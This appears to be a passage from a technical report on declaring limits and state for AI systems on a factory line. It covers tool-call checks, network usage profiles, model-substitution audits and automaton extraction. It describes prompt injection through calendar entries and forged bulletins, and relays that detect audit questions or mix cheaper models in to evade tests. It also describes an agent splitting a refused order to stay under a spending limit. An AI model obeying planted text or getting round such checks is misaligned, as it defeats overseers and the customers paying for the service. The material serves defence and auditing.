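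The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find and use other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a JSON file that lists the agent's name, address, login methods, accepted input types and skills. Each skill has a name, a prose description, tags and sample requests. The maintenance agent's card might list "order spare parts" with plain text as the input. A program can use this entry to find the agent, but it can check almost nothing about a request against the entry, because any sentence is valid plain text. The useful checks happen later, when the agent calls a tool.

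### Checking a request before it runs

Suppose the language model in the maintenance agent decides that a conveyor needs four new bearings. Ordinary code handles the model's reply in four steps:

1. The code looks up the requested action, and refuses the request if the action is not on the agent's list.
2. It checks the arguments. The part number must exist, and the quantity must be a whole number from 1 to, say, 20.
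3. It checks permissions, including whether the line's current mode allows orders and whether the price is within the spending limit.
4. It sends the order to the purchasing software.

Let *P(s)* be the set of actions that the rules permit in situation *s*. If the code carries out an action only when it belongs to *P(s)*, then every action carried out is permitted, whatever the model proposes. This guarantee does not depend on how the model works, so it still holds if the model is retrained or replaced with one from another supplier.

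It holds only if every route to the purchasing software runs through the check, the code is correct, and the model can't change the code or its settings. The values the code compares also have to be right. If the model fills in the price, it could enter €190 for a part that costs €1,900, so the code should take the price from the supplier's catalogue.

The MCP specification requires the server to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The server can also leave tools off its list if the caller has no permission to use them.

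*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of this check for agents that operate devices. For each capability of a device, a file gives the conditions for using it, the intended effect, the evidence that would confirm the effect, and the rules for retrying. In simulated tests with five agent frameworks, agents without the check made fifty calls to unavailable devices. The check blocked all fifty of these calls and still let all fifty permitted tasks finish. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the system depends on all relevant device actions passing through it.

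Checking the request alone is not enough for physical devices, because a device can acknowledge a command that had no effect, or time out after carrying one out. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robot has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door. If the door closes by itself after a sensor has confirmed that it was open, the software lets the robot open it again. If the robot has tried to put the object inside but no observation confirms the result, the software blocks a second attempt until it has better evidence. A check of types and ranges alone would pass both repeat requests.

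Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. The MCP maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send messages outside. A prompt injection in a calendar entry, for instance, could make the model send out the private data even if each call is valid. The checking code can record the session and block outgoing messages once the agent has read both private data and untrusted content. But this requires information about what each tool does, and if the only source is the tools' own annotations, the check still relies on hints.

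### A working precedent in home and office networks

Network equipment already enforces declarations of this kind for some simple devices. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines a file in which a device's maker lists the network connections the device needs. This Internet Engineering Task Force standard, also known as MUD or RFC 8520, covers Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are everyday objects with a network connection.

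When a connected light bulb joins a network, it sends out the web address of a file that lists the connections it should be allowed. A program on the network, the MUD manager, downloads the file and checks its signature. It translates general entries, such as "devices from the same manufacturer", into addresses on the local network. The router then allows the listed connections and blocks the rest. The bulb might need only one connection, to the service that links it with its owner's phone. A printer's file might let anyone print but allow only local users to open the settings page.

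If an attacker takes over the bulb, the router still blocks the bulb from reaching a news site, because enforcement does not depend on the bulb's software. However, the network's administrator decides whether to apply the maker's list. Owners of AI systems also want enforcement that does not depend on the system's own software.

Lear and colleagues say that the standard is unsuitable for general-purpose computers, whose makers cannot foresee what the machines will connect to, and for simple devices with very broad communication patterns. The packaging line's camera is like the light bulb, because its maker can foresee its connections. A maintenance agent that searches the web for spare parts is more like a laptop, and a list broad enough to allow its searches would hardly restrict it. The factory could make the list useful by limiting the agent to three approved suppliers, but the agent could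 then no longer find a cheaper fourth.

Few networks seem to use MUD. Two years after MUD was published, *Defining the Behavior of IoT Devices Through the MUD Standard* (Hernández-Ramos, Matheu and colleagues, 2021) found that it was "not yet widely deployed in real-world scenarios". *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, September 2026) still described adoption as limited, even though NIST's cybersecurity centre had built four working implementations, one with products from Cisco and other suppliers. The NIST guide to these implementations is voluntary.

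Lotto and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of writing an accurate file. In a large company, the firmware, cloud and network teams may each hold part of the necessary knowledge, which changes with each software version. Makers can record a device's traffic instead, but this is slow. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues report a project that recorded 28 devices for six months. Even a recording that long may miss a connection that the device makes only after a failure, and the router will then block that connection when the device needs it. Lotto and colleagues' tool can find such rare connections by searching the device's source code.

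A learned component has no readable rules for a tool to search, so an agent's provider cannot work out in advance every connection the agent will attempt. The provider can still list the permitted connections first and block all others. The boundary then holds, but the provider has to test whether the agent is useful within it.

*FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a device sends the web address of its file in the usual way, nothing proves that the device is entitled to that file. A compromised bulb can send the address of a genuine file for another of the same maker's products that has wider permissions. The signature is valid, so the router applies the wrong rules. *FIDEM* adds a cryptographic proof that takes about 5 milliseconds on a small commercial chip. AI declarations face a similar risk if a supplier attaches the signed file for one version of an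 agent to another version.

### Measured quantities and meanings

Some operating limits concern a measured quantity, such as light level. A usable limit of this kind specifies the range, the unit, and where and how often the quantity is measured, for example "400 to 600 lux at the belt, measured once a second". It also specifies what happens outside the range.

Such a check is imperfect, but its errors don't depend on the classifier, and an engineer can work out how large they are. If a lamp fails just after a reading, the next reading comes up to a second later, and at 200 parts a minute about three parts go past before then. A dirty sensor will read low, which the engineer can detect by comparing it with a clean one.

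The limit "no medical advice" is different because no instrument measures whether a sentence is medical advice. Customers might ask a shopping assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with wine, or which running shoes suit a sore knee. Reasonable people would disagree about whether answering at least the second question counts as medical advice. A list of forbidden words would be exact, but it would block a question about the history of aspirin and miss one about doubling "my little white pills".

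The provider will therefore probably use a classifier to judge the questions or the answers, and that classifier is also a learned component. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, of which 100 ask for medical advice, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the others. Each day it lets 5 medical questions through and blocks 198 harmless ones, about two for every question it blocks correctly. Making the classifier stricter or more lenient mostly trades one error for the other. Users can also rephrase a question until it passes, which does not happen with a light sensor.

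Ordinary code can guarantee that the filter ran on every question and that the assistant answered none that scored above the threshold. This guarantee is worth declaring, but it does not establish "no medical advice", which depends on the filter's error rates.

A provider can sometimes replace a limit on what an assistant says with a limit on what it can do. If the assistant must not prescribe medicines, the provider can deny it access to the prescribing system. Ordinary code can enforce this limit exactly, but it covers less than a ban on medical advice, since the assistant could still recommend a dose in conversation.

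### Operating domains for automated driving

Automated driving has the most developed form of declared limits. An operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, such as motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a shared vocabulary for these conditions. It groups them into scenery (such as road and junction types), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). OpenODD, from the vehicle-standards association ASAM, is a project for a machine-readable format that would let a simulator, for instance, read a domain and select test scenarios inside it.

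A domain written for software has to be precise, so "heavy rain" must become a rate in millimetres an hour. One limit may also depend on another, as when the maximum speed is lower on a wet road. The author also has to decide how to treat anything the file leaves out, such as hail. MUD blocks unlisted connections, but a car cannot prevent hail, so it can only detect that it has left its domain and then hand over to the driver or come to a safe stop.

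The car can detect some conditions more reliably than others. It can get its speed from the wheels and the type of road from a map and its position. To recognise roadworks, a flooded lane or a police officer directing traffic, it usually relies on cameras and a trained perception system, which may be the same learned component that the limit is meant to protect. If that component fails to recognise roadworks, the car may steer badly through them and will not register that it has left its domain, so the check is most likely to fail when it is needed. A separate source, such as a live map of roadworks, makes this failure less likely, but only for roadworks that somebody has reported.

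### Both kinds of limit on the packaging line

The packaging line needs both kinds of limit. The table gives the best available check for several of these limits and an example of what could still go wrong.

| Limit | Check | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 parts a minute | The controller's speed reading | A cracked housing at 150 parts a minute |
| Light at the belt between 400 and 600 lux | A light sensor | Glare from one unusually shiny part |
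| No oily parts | A second trained classifier, or a person | Oil that the classifier or the person misses |
| No orders in Manual | Purchasing code that reads the line's mode | A needless order just after the line returns to Producing |
| At most €2,000 without approval | Purchasing code with catalogue prices | A needless order for €1,900 |
| No orders without a reason in the machine data | Code that requires the number of a recent alarm | An order that cites an unrelated alarm |

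The spending limit in the supplier's declaration is ambiguous because the €2,000 could apply to each order, each day or each repair. If it applies to each order, an agent whose €5,000 order is refused could place three smaller ones instead. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, since many agents respond to an error message by retrying with a smaller quantity. A daily limit prevents this if the code adds up the day's orders.

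The last line sets a limit on meaning, which code can check only in part. Code can confirm that the alarm exists, is less than seven days old and came from the right machine, but a technician has to judge whether it justifies a new gearbox. The factory could use a second language model to review the orders, which would probably catch some bad ones but would also make mistakes.

The factory also has to decide what happens when a limit is breached. If the light drops too low, the controller can send every part to a bin for manual inspection. This is cautious, but if the limit is too tight, the bin will fill with good housings, and a worker may then switch the check off.

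### The worst permitted action

Enforcement at the boundary determines which actions a system can take, but not whether a permitted action is the right one. Its value therefore depends on how much harm the permitted actions can do.

With a €2,000 daily limit in the purchasing code and no other way to place orders, the maintenance agent cannot commit the factory to spending more than that per day without a person's approval, even if an attacker controls the model. The factory might well accept that risk without knowing anything about the model.

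The camera must be able to accept or reject a housing, so its declared interface has to permit both outputs. Even at a permitted belt speed and in good light, a classifier could therefore accept every housing, letting all the cracked ones be packed, and still comply with that interface.

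## Declared state

A provider who declares a system's state has to choose which parts of it to cover and show how anyone could find out their current values. A line manager who queries a bottle filler can get a one-word answer, such as Held. The same query about a maintenance agent that orders parts has several correct answers. The agent may be in Producing and running a particular version of a rented language model, with an order for bearings still open, and it may have read a supplier's service bulletin that morning. Any of these can change its next order.

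### What ISO/IEC means by a state

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines a state as "one of several stages or phases of system operation". Internal parameters and observable characteristics represent the state. TS 8200 defines a finite-state machine as PackML does, except that actions may accompany the transitions. Both definitions suit designed modes such as Idle or Execute better than they suit the agent's alarm log.

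A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain. Taken literally, this definition makes the camera's running state unsafe, because the camera occasionally misses a cracked housing. A supplier who declares that state safe must mean something weaker, for example that misses stay below a rate the buyer has accepted. The declaration should give that rate.

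An ISO/IEC document sets two conditions for controllability, the property that lets a person or another program intervene in an AI system. The system must be able to report its states to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions from the controller that change its state. The document describes a controllable AI system as an AI system joined to a control system. A camera with a learned classifier can therefore meet both conditions through ordinary code that reports "running" and carries out a stop command, even if nobody understands how the classifier works.

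The document also separates safety from success. A system can work as specified in an unsafe state, or fail in a safe one. On the packaging line, the combinations might look like this:

| | Works as specified | Fails to work as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The camera sorts type A housings, with misses below the agreed rate | A lamp fails, and the controller sends every part to manual inspection |
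| Unsafe | The camera returns valid answers about a product missing from its training data | The air jet jams while the belt runs, so "reject" has no effect |

ISO/IEC's example is a lender whose AI blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts the applicant won't repay. The system has failed, but according to the document this does not put it in an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, and the definition of a safe state does not specify whose unwanted consequences count.

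A learned component is troublesome when it is unsafe but still working, because the usual fault signals do not appear. A related problem is that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance. Designers can check whether their list of states is complete, but ISO/IEC acknowledges that "unidentified states can always exist". An unidentified state is presumably uncertain, and therefore unsafe under the document's definition. The camera's supplier can declare that its list of modes is complete, since programmers wrote them all, but it can't declare the same about the states of the whole system.

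### Four hard cases

ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose states that have a meaning in the business logic, last long enough for people to test and act on them, are observable by qualified people (through logs, for example), and can be entered through defined operations.

The Stopped state meets these recommendations easily. The Stop command puts the camera into it, the log records it, and it lasts until somebody sends Reset. But if the belt keeps running past the stopped camera, every cracked housing goes into a carton, so the supplier can declare Stopped safe only together with a rule that halts the belt or diverts the parts.

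Suppose the factory starts making housing type C, which was not in the classifier's training data. This matters to the business and may last a whole shift. But the classifier retains nothing between photographs, so nothing inside it has changed, and it returns "accept" or "reject" as before. If the line's controller tracks the current job, a programmer can turn the operating limit into a mode. The camera would enter "Unqualified product" whenever the job is neither A nor B, and all parts would go to the inspection bin. That mode meets all four recommendations. It does not cover an unannounced pigment change by the plastics supplier, because no operation marks the start of that condition and no log records it.

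An agent halfway through a plan poses a different problem. It may have ordered a gearbox but not yet booked the technician to fit it. If someone stops the agent then, the factory will have a gearbox and nobody to install it. This state may last two seconds, too short to test, or four days if the booking needs approval. An engineer can see the order in the purchasing software, but the planned booking exists only as a sentence in the model's output, and the model may drop it at the next step.

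ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes the atomic operation, which either happens completely or not at all. The programmers could try to make the order and the booking one atomic operation. If they can't, their code could record each step, so that "gearbox ordered, visit not booked" becomes a named state with its own transitions to other states. ISO/IEC suggests that a system can return to its original state when a transition fails, but warns that some side effects are irreversible. For example, the agent can cancel an order before the supplier ships it, but a technician who has already driven to the factory will still charge for the visit.

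The agent may also have read a misleading document, such as a forged bulletin that recommends replacing sound gearboxes. This state lasts as long as the bulletin stays in the model's input, or longer if the agent has copied a summary into its memory. A tester can create the state by planting a bulletin, but the log records only that the agent read it, not whether it misled the model. The provider can therefore declare the state "has read outside documents since the last reset", which ordinary code can track, but not the state "misled". The defined way to leave this state is to clear the conversation, which also deletes anything useful in it.

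### Four layers of state

In a system built on a language model, state has at least four layers, and different people can read each one.

| Layer | Example in the maintenance agent | How reliably someone can report it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Producing | Exactly, if the surrounding code is correct |
| Model version and settings | Model name, written instructions, degree of randomness, list of tools | Exactly by whoever runs the model; for everyone else it is a claim |
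| Conversation or memory | Alarms, open orders, the bulletin | Exactly as text, but with unknown effects on behaviour |
| Internal activations | The numbers the network computes while it processes the text | Only by whoever runs the model, and without agreed meanings |

The hosted models studied in *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) retain nothing between requests, so the agent operator's software sends the whole conversation again each time. The operator therefore has the full conversation, apart from any text the host adds, and can save, fingerprint and replay it.

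Reading the conversation history is not a reliable way to tell how it will affect a model, though. When Tian asked Gemma-3-27B for a random digit, it chose 3 in 94 per cent of fresh conversations, but after long conversations it chose 7 in 77 per cent of cases. Tian also had one model continue a conversation that another had begun. The second model's style moved towards the first's and was still closer to it six turns later. The state therefore includes a conversation's style as well as its facts.

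The activations add less information than their number suggests. The network computes them from the model and the text, so an engineer who has the exact model, settings and conversation can reproduce them exactly or nearly so. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that identical requests give slightly different numbers because the host processes them alongside other customers' requests and on different processors. The activations don't come with a short list of named conditions like PackML's, which researchers try to supply by extracting state machines from networks.

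A provider can report the mode in real time and publish a fingerprint of the version and settings. It can also report selected facts about the conversation, such as its length and whether it contains outside documents.

### Testing which model is answering

Each statement about behaviour in a declaration applies to one version of the system. The camera's figure of 4 misses in 2,000 came from one model file and no longer applies if the supplier installs another. The factory can check for a change by recomputing the file's fingerprint, because the file is on its own computer. The agent's supplier rents its language model and may have only a name to identify it.

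Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a one-line instruction was generally enough to make models from three other companies claim to be Meta's Llama.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a statistical one. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the endpoint, the network address where the hosted model answers. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. For each pair of replies, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). It then computes

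*D* = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average between the sets).

If the models are the same, *D* should be close to zero. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute *D* each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money). The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, accepting either precision as genuine, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some flagged endpoints differed from Meta's published model as much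 as an entirely different model would.

A provider who wants to cheat can evade this test. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit versions from the originals and got accuracies of about 50 per cent, no better than chance. They also mixed replies from genuine and 8-bit models, and reported that with 20 per cent of replies substituted, the statistical test's detection rate fell to its false-alarm rate. On smaller models the test was weak even without mixing, a less favourable result than Gao's.

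Some resellers do seem to substitute one model for another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access whose addresses appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match with another model supports substitution but does not prove it. An endpoint that passes may also serve a different model later.

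Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and repeat each of five such questions 50 times. Models have characteristic preferences, so the counts serve as a fingerprint. A chi-squared test gives a p-value *p*ⱼ for each of the *J* questions, and the auditor combines them as

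*T* = (1/*J*) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)].

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while a very small one adds a lot. If four questions give 0.5 and one gives 0.001, *T* is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing question can be enough. The benchmark covered 16 models and all 240 ways of passing one off as another. For the four claimed models in the cost study, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048 once the auditor had built a reference.

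This test compares behaviour rather than model files, so a change in settings can affect the result. Miao and colleagues kept the genuine model and changed only its instructions or sampling settings. With GPT-6 Sol, every large change, such as a new persona, led to rejection in every audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the time after minor changes. Such a rejection is correct if the provider declared its settings, since the model no longer matches them, but if the provider declared only the model's name, the test may falsely reject an honest provider.

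Two other tests are designed to tolerate legitimate differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for an overall shift in how typical the replies are, which a changed temperature (the setting for randomness) might cause, and then looks for individual replies that are still odd. *AgentProv* (2026) examines a model's choice of tools rather than its wording, because small changes to the instructions rarely alter that choice. Tool choice is also closer to what the factory cares about in the maintenance agent.

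### Substitution in the middle of a conversation

These audits mostly compare replies in fresh conversations, but an agent may work in one long conversation for days. A relay is a company that passes requests on to model providers. Tian studied one that sends the first four turns to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Since the customer pays for the whole history at every turn, the late turns cost the most, and the switch saves 52 to 61 per cent of the bill on an eight-turn conversation. The substitute picks up the genuine model's style from the history, which makes it harder to detect. A text classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek substituted for Claude Sonnet fell from 97 to 72 per cent when the switch came mid-conversation.

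These tests can also wrongly reject an honest provider's model. When Tian compared long conversations with fresh references, Gao's type of test rejected the genuine model in 55 to 100 per cent of repetitions for all nine models tried.

To fix this, the auditor sends the official model the same conversation history several times and ranks the relay's reply among the model's replies by how typical of the model each looks. With four reference replies, an honest relay's reply has a 1 in 5 chance of being the least typical. One turn therefore shows little, but the chance of ranking last four turns in a row is 1 in 625. The full method combines the exact ranks. On two commercial models, it wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of honest sessions and caught 81 per cent of substitutions after four turns, for about $0.45 with Claude Sonnet. The auditor must have access to the official model and match its settings.

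A relay can also try to detect the audit. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98 per cent of common audit questions, so a relay could answer those with the genuine model and cheat on everything else. The same-history test avoids this by using ordinary turns of the conversation. *KBF* (2026) also avoids it to some extent by using factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and costs about $0.67 an audit for GPT-6 Astra. The classifier detected none of these questions until it was given an example, and then detected 40 per cent.

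### Changes after an update

An honest host may still change a model without changing its name. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible next tokens. These numbers fluctuate, so the test compares their averages over two periods and shuffles the samples to estimate how much the averages would differ by chance. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

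The monitoring found 2.2 likely changes a year per Fireworks endpoint, 1.3 per Azure endpoint and 0.8 per Chutes endpoint. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new processors or software. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by finding inputs for which two next tokens are tied as most likely. Even a slight change to the model can then alter which of the two it returns.

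A fingerprint of the model file would miss some important changes, such as changes to the model's instructions, which leave the file unchanged. In three incidents in 2025, users of xAI's Grok on the social network X received a model with modified instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. A declared fingerprint should therefore also cover the instructions and other settings.

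A provider also cannot assume that an update affects only the skill it was meant to improve. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples and found a detectable change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. Such a change does not necessarily mean worse performance, since the measured distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their coding scores (*R*² = 0.39). If a monitor raises an alarm about a change, the factory cannot tell from the alarm whether the agent will now order more gearboxes it does not need. A sensible declaration would say that its behaviour lines lapse when the fingerprint changes or a monitor raises an alarm, and apply again only after the supplier has repeated the acceptance tests.

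### Attestation of the running model

All these tests infer which model is running from samples of its replies, and none can confirm which model produced a particular order the agent placed. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with verification based on a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. With the same model and seed, an auditor can check whether a given reply is the one the model should have produced, allowing for small numerical differences. This requires the host's cooperation and a copy of the model.

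Hardware attestation also requires the host's cooperation, but the customer does not need a copy of the model. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and model loaded there and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the declaration.

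Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 processor with a small Llama model. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, it fell by less than 3 per cent, from 971 to 943. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust special hardware, but they are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

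Attestation that covers every request largely defeats the tricks that work against statistical tests, such as mixing models or recognising audits. The customer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. Someone must also publish the right fingerprint, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software, because a signed fingerprint of unknown code shows only that the code has not changed. Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main obstacle.

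Attestation could establish that the maintenance agent now places orders using the language model the supplier tested. The result would be the same if the agent followed the forged bulletin, because it would still be running the declared model.

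## How a finite-state model is extracted from a trained network

The numbers inside a network don't correspond to named conditions, but the network as a whole may still behave like a machine with a few states. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to recover such machines from trained networks, mostly recurrent ones. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each item. This is literally a state, but it has far too many possible values to list in a declaration. To extract a finite-state model, researchers try to replace those values with a short list of states and a table of transitions, like the lists that a bottle filler publishes.

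### When two histories count as the same state

The usual target is a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects each sequence of inputs. Its formal definition has five parts, ⟨Σ, *Q*, *q*₀, *F*, *δ*⟩:

- Σ is the alphabet, a finite set of input symbols.
- *Q* is a finite set of states.
- *q*₀ is the initial state.
- *F* is the set of accepting states, a subset of *Q*.
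- *δ* is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and symbol.

The automaton starts in *q*₀ and applies *δ* once for each symbol in the input sequence. It accepts the sequence if it ends in a state in *F*. The sequences it accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if it is the language of some finite automaton.

Suppose a factory forbids a restart while an alarm is unacknowledged, and one acknowledgement covers all the alarms so far. The alphabet's three symbols are alarm, acknowledge and restart. Three states are enough for an automaton to accept every history that has kept the rule and reject the rest.

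| State | After alarm | After acknowledge | After restart | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Pending | Clear | Clear | Yes |
| Pending | Pending | Clear | Broken | Yes |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode explains why there are three states. Two histories *u* and *v* count as the same state if, for every sequence *w*, the language contains *uw* exactly when it contains *vw*. By this definition, the history "alarm, acknowledge" is equivalent to the empty history. The history "alarm" is not, because a restart after it would be a violation, even though no rule has been broken yet. According to the theorem, a language is regular exactly when its histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and its smallest automaton has one state for each class. Fisman explains in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that learning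 algorithms typically rely on this match between states and classes.

A small change to the rule can make a finite automaton impossible. If each alarm needs its own acknowledgement, a restart after five alarms requires five acknowledgements. Histories with different numbers of alarms then belong to different classes, so there are infinitely many classes. An engineer could build an automaton that counts up to 20 alarms, but it would be wrong about the twenty-first. Brackets that can nest to any depth cause the same problem, which is why they appear in many of the experiments below.

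### L* on the alarm rule

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, finds the smallest automaton for an unknown regular language using only queries about that language. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the two types of query it uses. A membership query tests whether a given sequence belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that language, and the reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly.

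L* records the answers in a table. Each row stands for a history, each column stands for a continuation, and each cell holds the answer for that history followed by that continuation. The algorithm treats two histories with identical rows as the same state until a new column separates them. The columns are a small sample of the infinitely many continuations in Myhill and Nerode's definition.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe a version of L* that would handle the alarm rule as follows:

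1. The table starts with one column, for the empty continuation. The empty history, "alarm", "acknowledge" and "restart" are all permitted, so their rows are equal. L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
2. The reply to this equivalence query is the counterexample "alarm, restart". L* adds "restart" as a second column.
3. The row for "alarm" now differs from the row for the empty history, so "alarm" becomes a second state. L* extends it by each of the three symbols. The row for "alarm, restart" is also new and becomes the third state.
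4. L* extends this third state too, and every extension matches a row that already has a state. The algorithm reads the transitions from the table and proposes the three-state automaton. The reply to this second equivalence query is "yes".

| History | Nothing more | Then restart | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Permitted | Permitted | Clear |
| Alarm | Permitted | Forbidden | Pending |
| Alarm, restart | Forbidden | Forbidden | Broken |
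| Acknowledge | Permitted | Permitted | Clear |
| Restart | Permitted | Permitted | Clear |
| Alarm, alarm | Permitted | Forbidden | Pending |
| Alarm, acknowledge | Permitted | Permitted | Clear |
| Alarm, restart, then any symbol | Forbidden | Forbidden | Broken |

The whole run takes two equivalence queries and membership queries on 17 different sequences. The version in Kyoto University's *Learning with queries* also checks that two histories with equal rows still have equal rows when extended by the same symbol.

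### Why a network cannot answer an equivalence query

To apply L* to a network that classifies sequences, a researcher uses the network in place of the rule. Membership queries are then easy to answer, because the researcher can run each sequence through the network and read the output.

Equivalence queries are much harder. A program can compare two finite automata by running both on the same inputs and recording each pair of states it reaches, and this process ends because the number of pairs is finite. In a network, almost every new sequence can produce a hidden state that no earlier sequence produced, and the program cannot assume that two slightly different hidden states will lead to the same verdicts later. Weiss and colleagues think that deciding equivalence exactly is likely to be intractable.

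Testing a trained network from outside doesn't avoid the difficulty, because nobody knows how large an automaton the network needs. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) explains that some test methods can settle an equivalence query with a guarantee, but only if the tester knows this size.

Angluin also shows that an exact search can take exponentially many queries. Suppose the hidden language contains a single sequence of *n* binary symbols. In the worst case, every membership query gets the answer "no" and rules out only one candidate, so the search needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. If a network behaves correctly except on one sequence of 40 binary inputs, a tester who knows the length might still need about a trillion queries to find it.

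### Splitting the hidden states into cells

Researchers had tried to make the hidden state finite before 2018. In 1996 Omlin and Giles proposed dividing the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals and treating each combination of intervals as one state. With 50 numbers, even two intervals for each give 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Other researchers clustered the hidden states, but they had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

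Weiss and colleagues start with all hidden states in one cell and split a cell only when they have evidence that it mixes different states. For each equivalence query, their program builds a rough automaton from the network, with the cells as its states, and compares it with the proposal from L* by exploring both in parallel. If the program finds a sequence that the network and the proposal classify differently, that sequence is a counterexample.

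In the other kind of conflict, one cell corresponds to two states of the proposed automaton. Suppose L* has proposed the three-state automaton for the alarm rule, and the network's hidden states are still all in one cell. The program reaches that cell with the empty history, which corresponds to Clear, and again after "alarm", which corresponds to Pending. The continuation "restart" distinguishes Clear from Pending, so the program runs "restart" and "alarm, restart" through the network. If the network accepts both, "alarm, restart" is a counterexample and L* has to revise its proposal. If the network accepts the first and rejects the second, the proposal was right about both, and the cell is too coarse. The program then splits the cell by fitting a boundary between the two hidden states, and starts the comparison again.

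Every counterexample is real, because the program has checked it on the network. Each state in the extracted automaton therefore reflects a distinction that the network makes. A "yes" is less reliable, because it means only that the proposed automaton agrees with the rough one. To avoid accepting a tiny automaton too early, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start and make the first split much finer than the later ones. In one experiment, the program still accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

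### Random sampling

Another way to replace an equivalence query is to draw sequences at random, run each one through the network and the proposed automaton, and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. If there is none, the program accepts the proposal. Angluin calculated how many sequences this takes. For the *i*-th equivalence query, the number is

*n*ᵢ = (1/*e*)(ln(1/*d*) + *i* ln 2),

where *e* is the error the user tolerates and *d* is the accepted risk of a misleading "yes".

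Suppose the proposal disagrees with the network on at least a share *e* of sequences. The chance that none of *n* random sequences reveals the disagreement is at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−*en*). Substituting *n*ᵢ for *n* in exp(−*en*) gives *d*/2ⁱ. The risks over all queries add up to at most *d*/2 + *d*/4 + *d*/8 + … = *d*. The term *i* ln 2 covers the extra risk from testing one proposal after another.

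For *e* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.01, the first query needs about 5,300 sequences and the tenth about 11,500. Reducing *d* tenfold for greater confidence adds about 2,300 sequences to each query, while reducing *e* tenfold for greater accuracy multiplies the number of sequences by ten.

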